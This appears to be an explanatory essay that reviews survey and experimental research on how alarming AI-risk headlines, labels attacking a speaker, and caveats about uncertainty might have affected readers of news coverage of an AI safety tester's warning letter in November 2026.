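Nobody appears to have tested whether the November 2026 articles changed readers' beliefs. Experiments with similar material suggest that frightening news about AI makes people rate the danger higher, usually by a modest amount, and that a hostile label can somewhat reduce a speaker's influence. But most of the participants were American or British, and no experiment is known to have studied readers of Hindi newspapers.

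### Alarming news about AI

The study that most closely matches this coverage is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). It tested some critics' argument that stories about human extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 of them British and the rest American. One group saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups saw five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results.

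On a five-point scale, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 6 or 7% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale, ratings in the third experiment rose by 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

The experiments showed no consistent sign that reading about extinction distracts people from AI's present harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms somewhat lower, but the larger third experiment did not reproduce this. Participants in every group thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones.

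Someone who scrolled past Dainik Jagran's headline about AI getting out of control may therefore have become slightly more likely to believe that it could. The result doesn't show that they would expect a crisis in 2027, because the capability question asked how likely AI was to cause "or be capable of causing" each problem, and a person could give a higher rating without expecting anything soon. Dainik Jagran also left out Jurkovic's prediction about jobs. If Indian readers resemble the participants, the omission probably didn't make them worry less about work, though it did keep them from learning that he worried about it too.

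The participants saw five headlines in a row, while most readers in November probably saw one about the letter. But similar warnings had already appeared throughout the autumn, and the Existential Risk Observatory, which surveys public awareness of the subject, has reported that it is rising. People who have heard a warning several times may change their minds less than people did in early 2024.

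A longer text might have a stronger effect. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, questioned 97 Americans before and after they read excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks. After reading, the participants had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a change and no change, were about 147,000 for the first result and 37 for the second. These factors measure the strength of the evidence for a change but not how far opinions moved.

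The result was inconclusive for readers' beliefs about whether humans might lose control of AI, which was Jurkovic's main fear. The finding about safety testing also has a weakness, because the researchers compared these readers only with their own earlier answers and asked different questions about testing before and after. If the second set of questions tended to produce more pessimistic answers, confidence would seem to fall even if nobody had changed their mind. The question about society was the same both times, so that result is more reliable.

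If confidence in safety testing does fall, that is awkward for METR, because an alarming article that introduces Jurkovic as a safety tester might reduce readers' trust in the work that makes him a credible source.

In the main part of the experiment, another 718 people read neutral descriptions of AI. Half the versions used human-sounding language, such as describing how AI models "think", and the others avoided it. The wording made little or no difference to people's opinions. A lively verb in a headline may therefore matter less than the claim it expresses. Punjabi Jagran's account of the year's hacking incidents changed the claim as well as the language, so this result does not justify it.

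A reader can accept a warning and still do nothing about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best on average, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last.

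The researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, and their method ranks messages against one another, so the lowest-ranked message may still have an effect. But if the ranking holds in India, Dainik Jagran cut the part of the letter most likely to get its readers to take political action. Breitbart may have kept a part that suited its readers better, because Nolan included Jurkovic's warning about biological weapons, and messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest participants.

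### Headlines that go further than the article

*The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2014) reports the standard experiment on misleading headlines. The headlines emphasised a secondary detail instead of the article's main point, without being false. The researchers then tested what readers remembered and what they concluded.

Readers of factual articles remembered details better when they fitted the headline than when they went against it. They still drew sound conclusions because they noticed the mismatch and corrected for it, according to the account quoted in StatsChat's *How headlines sometimes matter* (2014). With opinion pieces, a misleading headline also distorted readers' conclusions.

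News of Jurkovic's letter falls between the two, because the articles report as fact that a man holds an opinion. A reader who finished Dainik Jagran's article might remember that "experts" had warned about 2027, even though the text attributes that warning to Jurkovic alone. The "explosion" in Akila News' headline may have done less harm, because it is obvious salesmanship that readers can discount, whereas few would check how many experts Dainik Jagran cited.

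This applies only to people who read past the headline. Those who saw only the Deccan Chronicle's "AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030" had nothing to correct it with. *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning* counts a lack of qualifying information as a form of exaggeration, which fits this headline. It also explains why reading the article may not fully correct the headline's impression, because people use what they read first to organise what comes after.

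Nobody seems to have directly replicated the 2014 experiment, so the exact pattern of its results deserves little weight. The general finding, that a headline can affect how readers remember an accurate article, is easier to believe.

Ecker and colleagues also tested photographs, which is relevant to Breitbart's picture of Dario Amodei and Sam Altman. Participants read crime stories illustrated with the face of either the criminal or the victim. 5election's *How Headlines Change the Way We Think?* (2015) reports that they rated the victim more negatively if the headline had been about the criminal, although both the caption and the article made clear whose face it was. Similarly, readers could have associated some of the alarm in Breitbart's headline with Amodei and Altman. The effect would probably be weaker for two famous men, since many readers already had an opinion of them.

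The picture is less likely to have changed what readers thought of AI. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, an experiment within a nationally representative American survey, found that pictures of virtual assistants, robots and menacing machines from films had no effect on support for the technology. A single sentence of text had a small effect. Support for developing AI was 59% among people who read that it could solve many of the world's problems and 55% among those who read that it could end humanity.

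### The speaker's reputation

Nolan suggested that Jurkovic's employer was too close to Anthropic, and an experiment on attacks against scientists suggests that this kind of remark can be effective. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) showed 439 college students and then 199 adults scientific claims accompanied by an attack on the evidence, the scientist, or both. Alleging a conflict of interest damaged a claim about as much as attacking the evidence did, and perhaps as much as alleging fraud. The effects ranged from about 0.39 to 0.68 standard deviations, which psychologists usually regard as moderate or somewhat larger.

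If a hint works as well as an accusation, "Anthropic-aligned" could make readers doubt Jurkovic's warning. But participants in the experiment read an explicit charge against the person who made the claim, while Nolan only hinted at one against Jurkovic's employer. "Zealotry" also may not work in the same way, since some personal attacks did more damage than others, as Fradera (2018) pointed out in *Ad hominem attacks on scientists can be as damaging as critiques*. Barnes and his colleagues asked for further studies with different materials.

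The label could have more effect here than in the experiment. A reader who doubts a scientific claim can inspect the evidence behind it, but Jurkovic's estimate of even odds is largely a personal judgement, so a reader who stops trusting him has little else to go on.

In a newer experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT, which tried to correct an economic misconception they held. Some first read a short message saying the chatbot was biased against their party. This warning reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 28%.

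This is a substantial loss, but nearly three quarters of the effect remained. A Breitbart reader who remembered the September stories about METR's "woke globalists" might likewise discount Jurkovic's warning and still end up more worried. The comparison is loose, because people may forgive a human expert's politics more or less readily than a chatbot's. Participants also had three rounds of conversation with the chatbot, while Jurkovic had only a few paragraphs in someone else's article to persuade readers.

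The movement's name may have been a handicap. Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in effective altruism, tested how the public responded to different names for such work and found that people generally liked specific causes such as AI safety better than effective altruism as a whole. Faisal, who described METR by the work it does, therefore used the more appealing description, and Nolan used the less appealing one. However, people who like a term won't necessarily believe a forecast associated with it.

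It is less clear how much the flattering label in Dainik Jagran helped Jurkovic. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* reports surveys from 2023 to 2025 in which Americans trusted AI scientists less than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they feared that AI research was having dangerous unintended consequences. Jurkovic tests AI for dangers and shares this fear, so he might escape the distrust or even benefit from it. Indian readers may not share the distrust.

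Any effect of the labels may also fade. In a 1951 experiment, the psychologists Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave Yale students articles attributed to either a trusted or a distrusted source. An article on atomic submarines, for example, was credited to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper Pravda. The trusted sources changed more minds at first, but the difference had disappeared four weeks later, apparently because students remembered the argument better than its source. Later researchers have reproduced this only under certain conditions. But by Christmas, some of Breitbart's readers may have remembered the advice about food and forgotten how the site had described METR.

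### Whether caveats cost trust

Editors sometimes leave out uncertainty because they fear readers will trust a hesitant source less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this fear in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531.

In the first experiment, participants read a figure for British unemployment, India's tiger population or global warming. Some saw only the figure, some also saw a numerical range, and others also saw a sentence saying that the true number could be somewhat higher or lower. On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 without a caveat, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence.

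Across the four online experiments, a range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and hardly changed trust in the people behind it. A verbal caveat reduced trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the people by 0.21. On the BBC site, readers who saw that unemployment was "between 3.7% and 4.1%" trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as readers who saw 3.9% alone. In a later study of COVID statistics with 10,519 participants, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) similarly found that a range may have slightly reduced trust in the number but did not affect trust in the source.

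Jurkovic gave a range of 5 to 20% for 2027, but most outlets dropped it. These results suggest that including it would have hurt his credibility little. The last Akila News article may have hurt it more by saying in words that his figures were personal assessments while leaving out the figures, so readers had a reason to doubt him but couldn't judge how much.

The experiments used official statistics about the present, though, while Jurkovic was forecasting an unprecedented event. He also gave his range without a central figure. When van der Bles and colleagues reported in one experiment that British unemployment had fallen by between 17,000 and 215,000, trust in the number dropped by a little over a third of a standard deviation. It did not drop significantly when they also gave the central estimate of 116,000. Some loss of trust would be reasonable in any case, because readers who learn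 that a number is one man's judgement should trust it less than the official unemployment rate.

Partisan readers may respond to caveats much as other readers do. In the fourth experiment, people who disliked immigration trusted migration figures less than others did, but a caveat affected both groups in much the same way. So Breitbart probably lost no more of its readers' trust by keeping Jurkovic's caveats than another outlet would have.

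None of these experiments tested the effect of a condition like "absent a substantial deliberate slowdown". A fairly simple test would have one group read that humanity faces a 50% risk by 2030 and another read the same figure with the condition attached. Researchers could then ask both groups how high they thought the overall risk was and whether they wanted their government to slow AI down.
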